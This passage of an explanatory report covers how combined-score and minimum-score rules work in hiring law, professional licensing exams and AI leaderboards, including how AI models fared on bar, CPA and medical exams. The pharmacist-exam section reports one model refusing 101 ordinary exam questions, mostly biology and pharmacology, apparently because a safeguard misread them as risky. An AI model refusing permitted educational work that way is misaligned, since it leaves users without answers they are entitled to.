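The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for enforcement from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The law it helps enforce, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, has a three-step test. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. De Corte and colleagues regard a different weighting of the same tests as one such alternative, so an employer may have to defend its rule for combining scores as well as its tests.

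The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, June 2026) called the guidelines unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It argued that an employer should have to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose, but acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect.

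The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has stopped investigating disparate impact, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. In July, the agency listed the repeal of the guidelines among its plans, which National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described as a statement of intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines remain in place until the repeal is final, and workers can still sue under Title VII.

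### When a hard minimum is right

Some jobs require an ability that no other strength can make up for. An excellent navigation score won't help a pilot who can't see well enough to land safely. De Corte and colleagues give the example of a job that requires lifting 35 pounds, which sets the cutoff at that weight. In many other cases, they note, expected performance rises steadily with test scores, so no score naturally separates people who can do the job from people who can't.

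An employer can look for such a boundary in its own records. If people below a certain score nearly always fail at the job, however good their other scores are, a minimum is justified. If they only do somewhat worse on average, the employer should include the score in the total instead. The minimum should apply to what the job requires. If glasses fully correct a pilot's sight, a cutoff for eyesight without glasses excludes people who could fly safely. Since a single measurement can be wrong, applicants who narrowly miss a minimum should get a second test. The employer can then rank everyone who meets the minimum by total score, and doesn't need cutoffs on the remaining tests.

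## Have AI systems met the pass rules of professional exams?

Licensing exams help determine who may practise law, accountancy or medicine. Their designers must decide which weaknesses a candidate may offset with strengths elsewhere and which would endanger clients or patients, and their rules differ widely. People cite these exams as evidence about AI, but a report that a model "passed" may be based on the total score, one part of the exam or every part. When researchers have checked each part, recent models have usually cleared the written cutoffs by a wide margin. But passing an exam is only one of the requirements for a license.

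### The pass rules

| Exam | A candidate passes with |
|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US law) | a total, out of 400, at or above the state's pass mark |
| NextGen bar exam (US law, from July 2026) | a total, between 500 and 750, at or above the state's pass mark |
| CPA exam (US accountancy) | 75 on each of three core sections and on one of three optional ones |
| USMLE (US medicine) | a pass on Step 1, 218 on Step 2 CK and 200 on Step 3 |
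| Japanese medical exam (2025) | 160 out of 200 on the required questions, 221 out of 300 on the rest, and at most three prohibited answers |
| Japanese pharmacist exam (2026) | 426 out of 686 overall, 70% on the required questions, 30% on each subject within them, and at most two prohibited answers |

The Uniform Bar Exam is compensatory throughout. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, or NCBE, gives the multiple-choice part 50% of the weight, the essays 30% and the practical writing tasks 20%. It first converts the written scores to the multiple-choice scale so that differences in units don't change what the weights mean. In a state with a pass mark of 270, someone who earns 160 of the 200 multiple-choice points needs only 110 of the 200 points for writing.

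The NextGen bar exam, which began to replace the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2026, tests more kinds of legal work but still combines the scores into a single total. The guidance brief from NCBE (2025) describes this total as a weighted composite of scores on multiple-choice questions, client-counselling sets, drafting sets and longer performance tasks. States still choose their own pass marks, although NCBE recommends one between 610 and 620.

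The CPA exam licenses certified public accountants. *Everything You Need to Know About the CPA Exam*, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, lists three core sections (auditing, financial accounting and tax) and three disciplines, of which each candidate picks one. The rule is conjunctive, because a candidate must score at least 75 on each of the four sections taken. A candidate with 99, 99, 99 and 74 fails despite an average of almost 93, while one with 75 on all four passes. Within a section, though, good answers make up for bad ones.

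The Virginia Board of Accountancy gives CPA candidates 30 months to pass all four sections of the exam. According to AICPA, many states have adopted that window, which used to be 18 months.

American doctors take the three Steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 covers the science behind medicine, Step 2 CK covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 covers managing patients without supervision. The USMLE program sets a separate passing standard for each Step, so a high score on Step 1 can't make up for a failing score on Step 3. A committee reviews the standards every few years, and USMLE (2023) announced the latest change to Step 3, which raised the passing score from 198 to 200.

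Japan's medical exam adds a limit on dangerous answers. Under the rule in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025), candidates must reach a cutoff on each of two totals and choose no more than three prohibited options. Kasai and colleagues explain in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (2023) that these options are decisions a doctor in Japan should strictly avoid, such as suggesting euthanasia, which is illegal there, or removing the womb of a patient who wants children when a viable alternative exists.

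Suppose a candidate chooses a prohibited option on four required clinical questions, worth three points each, and answers everything else correctly. The candidate scores 188 out of 200 on the required part and full marks on the rest, but still fails because of the prohibited choices. The British driving test has a similar rule for serious faults, but a single one is enough to fail. A driving examiner has seen the fault happen, whereas one prohibited answer on paper may be a slip.

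The cutoff for the required questions stays at 160, but the cutoff for the remaining questions changes from year to year. It was 209 in the ministry's 2021 announcement, 230 in the 2024 one and 221 in 2025, while the share of candidates who passed stayed between 91% and 93%. Obunsha's *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026) shows that the 2026 pass rate was in the same range. A score of 215 on the remaining questions would have met the cutoff in 2021 but not in 2024, so anyone who claims that an AI system passed has to say which year's exam it took.

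The pharmacist exam combines even more rules. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第111回薬剤師国家試験合格基準及び正答について* (2026), which gives the pass criteria and answers for the 2026 exam, sets a minimum total score, a minimum for the required part, a low minimum for each subject in that part and a limit on prohibited answers. Because of the subject minimums, a candidate can pass with a mediocre score in chemistry but not a very low one.

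### Why some exams use a total and others don't

The main argument for a total score is reliability. Schwartz (2026), in *The Testing Column*, explains that NCBE bases licensing decisions on the most reliable score, which is almost always the overall one. Component scores are often much less reliable, and people read too much into small differences between them. NCBE reports how candidates did on different question types and areas of law, but intends this to help those who failed prepare for another attempt.

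As in the selection of gifted pupils, separate cutoffs also tend to lower the pass rate, by an amount that depends on how the parts correlate. If 80% of candidates reach the cutoff on each of four parts, the share who reach all four can range from 20% (if nobody fails more than one part) to 80% (if the same people fail every part).

The argument for separate cutoffs is that the public may need every new professional to know certain things. For example, an accountant's skill at auditing doesn't help a client with a tax problem. AICPA says the current CPA model covers the topics all new accountants must know to protect the public interest.

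This alone doesn't explain why bar candidates are judged on a total score, since a client with a property dispute doesn't benefit from a lawyer's knowledge of criminal law. The amount of testing in each subject is a better explanation. Each CPA section is a four-hour exam, long enough to give a fairly reliable score, while a bar candidate may answer only one essay on a subject. The NextGen exam also combines research, drafting and counselling in the same tasks, which makes it harder to divide into independent parts.

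A rule that requires a pass in every section fails some qualified candidates through bad luck, as a series of hiring cutoffs does. Letting CPA candidates retake a failed section within the 30-month window makes the rule much less harsh without lowering any minimum.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known claim about AI and a licensing exam comes from Katz and colleagues' 2023 paper *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. That was well above the pass mark in every jurisdiction that used the exam. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and practical tasks. OpenAI said that a score at this level put the model around the top 10% of test takers.

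Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, examined the percentile and the score separately. The top-10% figure seemed to come from comparing the model with people who took the exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July and were trying again, so the group was weaker than usual. Martínez estimated the model's percentile against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays and practical tasks |
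|---|---|---|
| July test takers | below the 69th percentile | about the 48th |
| First-time test takers | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

The choice of comparison group also matters for people. Schwartz warns that someone with similar scaled scores in February and July may get quite different percentiles, and that a percentile doesn't show how close a candidate came to passing. A model at the 48th percentile among people who passed scored higher than nearly half of them, so it also passed.

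Because the exam combines its sections into one total, GPT-4's multiple-choice answers made up for writing that would have been in the bottom fifth among new lawyers. The same rule applies to human candidates. But the total of 297 shows little about whether the model could write like a competent lawyer. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how Katz and colleagues had graded the written work, so the written half of the total is less certain.

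GPT-4 met the rule if those grades were fair. The result doesn't apply to the NextGen exam, which has a different scale and new kinds of task. The essay percentiles also don't describe current AI, because much stronger models have followed. To show that one of these models passes the new exam, somebody would have to grade its drafting and counselling answers to the official standard. Multiple-choice accuracy alone can't show that a model passes either version.

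### Accountancy, section by section

Under the CPA rule, researchers have to check each section. Eulerich and colleagues did this in *Is It All Hype?*, testing ChatGPT on the CPA exam and three other accounting certification exams. With GPT-3.5, it averaged 53.1% and passed none of the exams. Switching to GPT-4 added 16.5 percentage points, showing the model some worked examples added 6.6, and letting it use tools such as a calculator added 8.9. With all three changes, it averaged 85.1% and passed every section of every exam.

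The researchers showed that the 85% average didn't hide a failed section, which makes this better evidence than a total alone. How comparable the result is to a human pass depends on the help the AI received. CPA candidates have a calculator but get no worked examples during the exam. The percentages are also only a proxy for the official scale, on which a score of 75 doesn't mean 75% correct.

The exam has also changed since then. ChatGPT took a version in which all four sections were compulsory, but the version launched in January 2024 introduced the choice of disciplines, so the old result doesn't cover every section a candidate can now choose. It would be surprising if current models failed where GPT-4 succeeded, but the rule requires a result for each section, so a general impression of progress isn't enough to show that they pass.

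### Medical exams and prohibited answers

Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on sample questions for all three Steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. It scored about 93% on Step 1, 97.5% on Step 2 and 95% on Step 3. Human candidates typically pass with around 60%, so the model cleared each Step easily. But the sample questions are public, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

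The Japanese results are more informative because the pass rule is partly noncompensatory, so a high score alone isn't enough to pass. *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that GPT-4 scored 82.7% on the required questions of the 2023 exam, just above the 80% cutoff, and 77.2% on the others, just above the 74.6% cutoff. These figures cover only the 262 questions without images. Kasai and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed every year of the exam they tried, but that language models sometimes chose prohibited options, including euthanasia.

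Choosing the right answer is also different from knowing which wrong answer is dangerous. In *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options*, Yano, Ohashi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and OpenAI's later model o1 15 questions with prohibited options, asking first for the correct answer and then for the prohibited one. In Japanese, GPT-4 got 12 answers right and identified 11 prohibited options, while o1 got all 15 answers right but identified only 13 prohibited options. On the real exam, o1 would have stayed within the limit on prohibited choices because all its answers were correct, and its two mistakes about what was dangerous would have gone unnoticed. Fifteen questions are too few for a strong comparison between the models, but the two misses are enough to show that a model can answer a question correctly without recognizing the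 dangerous option.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) applied the full Japanese rule to four 2025 models: GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams, including those with images, and got between 95.6% and 97.2% right. All four reached both cutoffs in both years, and none chose a prohibited option. On the part with a 2025 cutoff of 221, they scored around 290, while a Japanese exam school put the average student at about 230. The ministry published the 2025 questions and answers after the models' stated training cutoffs, so memorization is unlikely to explain that year's results.

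This is a clear pass on every part, but it's weaker evidence that the models recognise dangerous choices, because a model that rarely errs will rarely choose one anyway. Suppose a model gets 4% of questions wrong and picks at random among the four wrong options. On a question with one prohibited option, it will choose that option 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues report about ten questions with such options per exam, while Kasai and colleagues count at least 25 prohibited choices. With 10 to 25 such questions, this model would choose no prohibited options on a given exam 78% to 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance that four such models would choose none across two exams would be between 13% and 45%. A better test would be to ask the models about the danger directly, as Yano and colleagues did.

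### A high total with a missing subject

The pharmacist exam shows that a total score can hide a gap in a model's performance even when the model knows the material. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) gave four models all 345 questions of Japan's 2022 exam. GPT-5.5 got 99.1% right, Gemini 3.5 Flash 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 96.8%. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of the Fable 5.2 that Mollick called "almost" AGI, got 69.9%. It refused to answer 101 questions and got 241 of the other 244 right.

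The refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. Fable 5 refused 18 of the 20 questions in biology and 29 of the 40 in pharmacology, but none of the 95 on pharmacy practice. The likely cause is a safeguard against biological and chemical misuse that misclassifies exam questions as risky requests, although the researchers couldn't inspect the safeguard.

According to the study, all four models exceeded the official pass threshold, but the subject minimums make that doubtful for Fable 5. In the 2026 exam, the required part has five biology questions, so a candidate must get at least two right to reach 30%. Fable 5 answered only two biology questions in the whole exam. Under the 2026 layout and rule, it could pass only if both were in the required part and it got both right. It would also need to stay above the minimum in pharmacology, where it answered 11 of 40 questions.

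Whether Fable 5 should fail depends on what the result is used for. As a measure of knowledge, 98.8% on the questions it answered is excellent, and treating its refusals as a lack of knowledge would be a mistake. But a pharmacy that needed answers about how drugs work would care about the refusals, whatever caused them. The subject minimum reflects that concern, which the total score mostly does not.

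### Abilities that the exam takes for granted

The four models in the Liu study scored higher on the licensing exam than nearly all new Japanese doctors, but Liu and colleagues do not conclude that the models are better qualified. They say that licensing questions probably overestimate how well a model would do in practice, because the questions have fixed answers and little ambiguity, while real patients arrive with several illnesses and incomplete histories.

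Human candidates face the same artificial questions, so the objection needs a further reason to treat AI systems differently. An exam tests only a sample of what a job requires, and examiners leave out many abilities because nearly everyone who sits the exam has them. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can remember a client from last week or count the people in a room. A pass is good evidence of a person's overall competence partly because people who know the law have also grown up, finished school and dealt with other people. This link between tested and untested abilities may be much weaker in an AI system. The case for a single IQ score similarly depends on how abilities correlate in the population that took the test.

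Some evidence for a weaker link comes from the exams. The most common errors that Liu and colleagues could classify were misreading images (32 cases) and choosing several options when told to choose one (31 cases). In all 31, the correct option was among those chosen. A student who knew the medicine would seldom lose marks that way. The models also tended to confuse left and right on X-rays and CT scans, where the patient's left appears on the viewer's right. Fable 5's refusals are another example, since examiners don't need to test whether pharmacy students are willing to discuss biology.

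The models' exam scores don't show whether they have the other abilities a doctor or lawyer needs, so somebody has to test those abilities directly. That may be easier with an AI system than with a person, because the system doesn't tire and a tester can run it on thousands of realistic cases without endangering anyone. The examples above don't prove that the models lack these abilities, and they come from models of 2025 and mid-2026, so particular faults may already be gone.

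Professions don't rely entirely on the presumption for people either. This Way to CPA, a guide for prospective accountants, lists education, experience and ethics requirements alongside the exam. American lawyers normally need a law degree and must pass a character check, and doctors need a medical degree and supervised training. Until 2020, American medical students also had to take Step 2 CS, a part of the USMLE in which they examined actors playing patients. After the program dropped it, medical schools and hospitals took on more of the work of checking clinical skills.

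Licensing can be seen as a multiple-hurdle procedure in which the exam is one hurdle. The exam can be narrow because other hurdles cover what it leaves out. An AI system that passes the exam has met only one of the requirements for a license. So even if GPT-4 passed the bar exam, it doesn't follow that it was qualified to practise law.

The other hurdles were designed for people, and some arguably make little sense for an AI system. The degree is one example, since six years of medical school are partly a way to acquire knowledge, and the models' knowledge can already be measured. The argument is weaker for supervised practice, where a trainee who can't handle an ambiguous case or admit uncertainty is likely to be found out. A hospital could run a similar trial for an AI system, with a doctor reviewing each decision. But a human trainee who passes remains the same person afterwards, whereas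 a developer can replace a model within months, so a successful trial of Claude Fable 5 wouldn't automatically qualify Fable 5.2.

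## Does the scoring rule change which AI model ranks first?

A leaderboard compares AI models with one another, whereas a licensing exam compares each candidate with a fixed standard. The leaderboard's operators usually have to combine scores from many tests, or benchmarks, into one ranking. The rule they use can determine which model ranks first when the leading models have different strengths, but it hardly matters if one model is ahead on nearly every benchmark. In that case, random variation in the data may matter more.

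### Five ways to combine tests

- **Plain average:** add up a model's scores and divide by the number of tests.
- **Average after rescaling:** first put every test on a common scale, for instance with the worst model at 0 and the best at 1, then average.
- **Mean win rate:** count how often a model beats a rival, over all tests and all rivals, and divide by the number of comparisons.
- **Borda count:** with m models, give the best model on a test m − 1 points, the next one m − 2, and so on down to 0, then add up the points from all the tests.
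- **Bradley-Terry model:** estimate a strength for each model from the results of head-to-head contests.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a leaderboard to an election in which the models are the candidates and the tests are the voters. The two kinds of average depend on how far apart the models score on each test, while the mean win rate and the Borda count depend only on the models' order. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean win rate and the Borda count always produce the same ranking.

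The best-known use of the Bradley-Terry model is LMArena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. This method gives a model more credit for beating a strong opponent, which matters when models face different opponents. If every pair meets equally often, counting wins gives the same order.

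### Three rules, three winners

Suppose three models take three tests. A scores (100, 60, 50), B scores (62, 62, 62) and C scores (40, 80, 80).

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | 62 | 66.7 | A |
| Average after rescaling each test from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.67 | C |
| Borda count | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Minimum | 50 | 62 | 40 | B |

A wins on the average because its 60-point lead over C on the first test outweighs the 20 and 30 points by which it trails C on the other two. Under the Borda count, the size of that lead doesn't matter, and C wins because it comes first on two of the three tests. B is never first on any test, but its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of A or C. Like the balanced option (48, 48) discussed earlier, B can't come first in a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

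Rescaling also moves C ahead of A, even though the scores are still averaged. The scores range over 60 points on the first test but only 20 and 30 on the others, so putting all three tests on the same range makes each point on the second and third tests worth more. This hides a real difference if the models vary more in the ability the first test measures, but it removes a distortion if that test just has a more generous marking scheme.

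### What one current index does

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the weights for version 5.0.1:

| Category (25% each) | Tests and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
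| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

A model's total can hide large differences between categories. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. Its total is 26.0, and a model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total.

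The influence of AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week business projects, depends on how the firm rescales its results as well as on its percentage weight. The test produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which the firm converts to a score from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 5 percentage points on this test and 0.75 points on the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much.

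The index is compensatory across tests, but some of its tests use noncompensatory rules. A model gets zero for an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however many objectives it completes. A FrontierCode answer scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion. The British driving test similarly adds up minor faults but fails a driver for a single dangerous one.

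The choice of tests also changes over time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, dropped another and shifted weight towards agentic tasks, in which models use tools over many steps. A model that is good at such tasks could rise in the rankings without improving. Changing the grading seems to have mattered less, because the rankings stayed largely the same when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its AI graders in August.

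### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have a short list of reasonable properties all at once. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to leaderboards. Take a rule that uses only the order of the models on each test and that must give a consistent ranking whatever those orders are. With at least three models and three tests, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

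- If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test, and not on which other models are present.
- No single test always decides the ranking.

The Borda count and the mean win rate violate the condition about other models. Suppose somebody adds D (50, 50, 40) and E (45, 45, 35) to the example. A and B beat both newcomers on every test, but C loses to both on the first test. The Borda points become 9 for B and 8 each for A and C, so B moves from second place to first, although the scores of A, B and C are unchanged. A developer could exploit this. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that adding many slightly weaker models can raise a model's rank under the mean win rate.

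Comparing models in pairs, with the win going to whichever does better on more tests, avoids this problem but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it did with Thierry's 14 cars. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in results from HELM, a collection of language-model tests, when they compared three models on accuracy, speed and length of output. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. By trying different sets of three criteria, the researchers found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects.

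The plain average has neither problem, because it uses the sizes of the scores and so falls outside the theorem. But it requires a point to mean the same on every test. Zhang and Hardt note that a test with a wide spread of scores can otherwise dominate the ranking, and that models may gain points more easily on some tests than on others.

### How far rankings move

Zhang and Hardt also measured the instability of seven real leaderboards that average scores. They replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones, choosing the amounts to disturb the ranking as much as possible. This shrinks the gaps between models on a test without changing their order. Leaderboards whose tests disagreed more about the order of the models tended to be disturbed more. The correlation was 0.96 when they measured disturbance by the share of pairs of models that swapped places, and 0.77 when they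 used the largest change in any model's rank. On SuperGLUE, whose language tests mostly agree, 12% of pairs could swap, compared with 54% on the more varied OpenLLM leaderboard.

Shrinking the gaps on a test has the same effect as giving it less weight, and the researchers allowed enough noise to remove nearly all of a test's weight. So the result mostly shows, unsurprisingly, that weights matter when tests disagree. But 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs could still swap places when at least half of the answers on every test stayed intact. Avoiding diverse tests would be a poor solution, since copying one test a hundred times would give a perfectly stable ranking but measure only one thing.

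Zhang and Hardt added weaker models to eleven leaderboards based on win rates and tracked how the order of the top fifth changed. Diversity was again correlated with instability, but less strongly, at 0.61 and 0.50 on the same two measures.

Changing the rule while keeping the scores fixed can also have large effects. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) applied voting rules to SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE, where the average had put AI systems ahead of a human baseline. On GLUE, all five voting rules in the main comparison kept the same system in first place, but the human baseline rose from 15th to second under two of them, one that counts only first places and one that favours them. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline came first outright under three of the five rules. People had the best scores on some tasks and worse ones on others. Those AI systems are long out of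 date, but the example shows that a headline about AI overtaking people on a set of tests can depend on averaging the scores.

Adding a model can also change the order near the top. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above, partly because Llama-2 was faster than Claude. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

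Their main result is more encouraging. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of results, but real results have more structure. Suppose the models can be placed on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each criterion ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it. If the number of criteria is odd, majority comparisons then always give a consistent ranking. They also do so if no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of models.

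In 198,702 cases from HELM, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The high rate makes real conflicts look rarer than they are, because four of the six criteria were slightly different measures of accuracy. Three accuracy criteria gave a consistent ranking every time, while one accuracy criterion combined with speed and length did so in 80.84% of cases. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other. If no model does, they would publish a shortlist of the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

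### When the rule hardly matters

If one model scores at least as well as another on every test, it can't rank lower under any of the rules above. So a model that scores at least as well as all the others on every test ranks first whichever of these rules a leaderboard uses, though other models may tie with it.

The rule also matters little when the tests agree closely about the models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 models and four mathematics competitions. Each competition had 30 questions, and every model attempted each question 80 times. The researchers compared each method's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The mean agreement was between 0.93 and 0.95, and between 19 and 34 of the methods gave exactly the same order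 as average accuracy. The lowest agreement, 0.68, was for one of the methods that use voting rules or weight questions by difficulty.

This is good evidence for tests of a single subject, but not for an index that mixes science with office work. High correlations can also be misleading if the models compared include very weak ones. Two tests may both rank 15 old models below five new ones but put the five in different orders.

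### The rule and the data

The same study separates the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of chance. On the hardest of the four competitions, with 80 attempts per question, the rankings from the other methods had an agreement of 0.95 with the ranking by average accuracy. Ranking by average accuracy on only one attempt per question had an agreement of just 0.79 with the 80-attempt version. With 20 models, an agreement of 0.95 means about five pairs are in a different order, while 0.79 means about 20 are. For these tests, running more attempts would improve the ranking more than using a better formula.

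Rankings based on votes can be just as fragile. Huang and colleagues took 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then known, and searched for the smallest set whose removal would change the top model. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a far weaker model. Both rankings used the Bradley-Terry model, so the change came entirely from the data.

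The researchers looked for the most damaging votes, so removing two random votes would rarely matter. The swap was possible only because the top two models were almost tied. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust, and changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). LMArena now sensibly shows models as tied when the margins of error around their scores overlap.

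More votes wouldn't help if users want different things. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) imagine six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, tastes are more mixed, but 60% of users still prefer the model with the earlier letter in every pair. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on these pairwise shares, so it ranks the models from a to f in both cases. The top three include every user's favourite in the mixed population, but in the divided one they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

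Haghtalab and colleagues propose that no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one model outside a ranking's top k to every model in the top k. The ranking for the divided population fails this test at k = 3, since 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c. In a simulation based on LMArena's data, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed at k = 4 and k = 5 when users interested in the same kind of prompt had similar tastes. The researchers' own methods passed at every k. Each simulated user had a fixed ranking of 20 models, which real users may not have, so the simulation is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how common it is.

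### One success or every success

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often run each task several times and combine the results. If one success is enough, the rule is disjunctive, and testers call the result pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If every attempt must succeed, the rule is conjunctive, and they call the result pass^k. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compares the highest score among the attempts with a cutoff for pass@k, and the lowest score with the same cutoff for pass^k.

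If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

- any of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- every one of k attempts succeeds with probability pᵏ

With p = 0.7 and three attempts, these are 97.3% and 34.3%. Testers don't know p, and putting the observed success rate into the formula for "any" gives a result that is slightly too low on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard correction. If C of N attempts succeeded, it is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

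1 − (number of ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (number of ways to choose k of the N attempts)

With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, this gives 1 − 21/45, or about 53%, where the simple formula gives 51%.

If each model had the same chance of success on every task, both rules would rank the models in the same order. But for real models, some tasks are much easier than others, and this can reverse the ranking. For example, model P might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, while model Q has a 50% chance of solving each task.

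| Model | One attempt | Any of three | Every one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Q wins easily if one success is enough, and P wins easily if every attempt must succeed.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested AI models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed every check, including checks that the model had not changed the wrong records. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt rate, at 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. Its lead over Kimi-K3 was about 9 percentage points on single attempts, but about 30 when all 20 had to succeed.

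The Opus 5 result is better than it may look, because a model with a 66.5% chance of success on every task would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. Opus 5 must therefore be dependable on nearly half the tasks and much weaker on the others.

Coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when the researchers required all three attempts to succeed instead of any one. But in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, GPT-6 Astra got the same result under both rules on one group of tasks. On another group, 11 of 13 agents never got a task right three times in a row, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks.

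The right rule depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try 20 times and keep any proof that passes, so "any" is a fair measure. A bank can't discard 19 wrong refunds, so it needs something close to "every". Scores under "every" also depend on the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time on each task would pass all 20 attempts on only 82% of the tasks. The cutoff for a successful attempt can change the ranking too. *Claw-Eval*'s ranking by "every" barely changed when the cutoff moved from 0.75 to 0.80, with an agreement of 0.93, but agreement fell to 0.74 at a cutoff of 0.90.

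## Can one score say how general an AI system is?

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a percentage to show how close an AI system comes to the cognitive breadth of a well-educated adult, something a leaderboard ranking does not show. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, even though it got zero on one of the ten abilities tested. A critic who applied a stricter rule to almost the same data got 24%.

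### Ten abilities at 10% each

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research into which mental test results rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and give each remaining broad ability 10% of the total. The table shows each result as a percentage of full marks for that ability.

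| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 70 |
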